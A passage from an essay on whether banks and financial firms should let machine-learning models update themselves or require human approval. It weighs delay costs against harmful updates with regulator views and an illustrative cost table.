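One argument for wider adaptation is that a fixed model is also risky. The pandemic made many financial models unreliable in 2020, and firms struggled to recalibrate, retrain and replace them. GFMA, the industry body, welcomed the Financial Stability Board's recognition that not adopting AI can create risks. The same reasoning applies to a firm that adopts a model and then can't change it in time.

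Regulators have also begun to rely less on a single check before use. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), Britain's Mills Review sees a need to move from validating models at deployment towards monitoring them live, partly because AI models may update continuously. Monitoring that is good enough to catch a fixed model's decline should also catch many harmful updates. Requiring a person to approve every update might then add little, especially if that person has only ten minutes each night to review a new version.

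A great practical advantage of a general ban is that examiners could check it by comparing the version in use with the version the firm had approved. Any difference would be a breach. To check a firm's answers to the nine questions above, they would have to judge its estimates of loss rates and detection times, which the firm has an incentive to make optimistic. Knight, for example, might well have pointed an examiner to its $2 million limit, even though no automatic control enforced it. A ban would also protect people outside the firm, whose losses the firm leaves out of its calculation.

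However, a ban would be hard to define. Suppose a fixed model flags any payment more than ten times a customer's average over the past 30 days. Its weights never change, but the average does, so a thief can gradually make larger purchases until a very large one no longer looks unusual. If a ban allowed this kind of model, firms could move much of their learning from the model into its inputs. If the ban covered it, some of the most common fraud-detection tools would be prohibited. Payment companies would also be unable to tighten their thresholds automatically during an attack, which is among the safest kinds of self-modification.

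Deutsche Bundesbank's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector* (2020) rejected mandatory prior approval by supervisors except for models that set minimum capital requirements, but insisted on rigorous validation and human accountability. This leaves firms a lot of freedom in lending and insurance pricing, although the loss condition suggests more caution there.

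Both sides could probably agree to let a newsletter model change itself, but not a capital model. They disagree about the cases in between, partly over how much it costs to wait for approval, which a bank can estimate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bank faces 30 new scams a year, and each costs £20,000 a day until the bank responds.

| How the bank updates its model | Cost of delay per year | Cost of harmful updates per year | Total |
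|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | None | £300,000 | £300,000 |
| With approval after two days | £1.2 million | None | £1.2 million |
| With approval after four hours | £100,000 | None | £100,000 |

As in the earlier example, the automatic system makes five harmful updates a year, each costing £60,000. Approval is worth having if it takes less than 12 hours and reviewers catch all of these updates, or less than six hours if they catch only half. The figures would be different at a real bank, but the argument for automatic updates is much weaker when approval is quick.

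Delaying an update to a credit model by a few weeks usually costs little, while one harmful update could cost millions, so it makes sense to require human approval. For a market maker, waiting even a minute to adjust a quote could be expensive, and people cannot approve each adjustment. The firm must either trust automatic limits or not run the system.

A bank can also vary the arrangement by time of day. If its fraud analysts go home at 6 p.m., the system could tighten its own thresholds overnight, up to a fixed limit, and the analysts could confirm or reverse the change in the morning.
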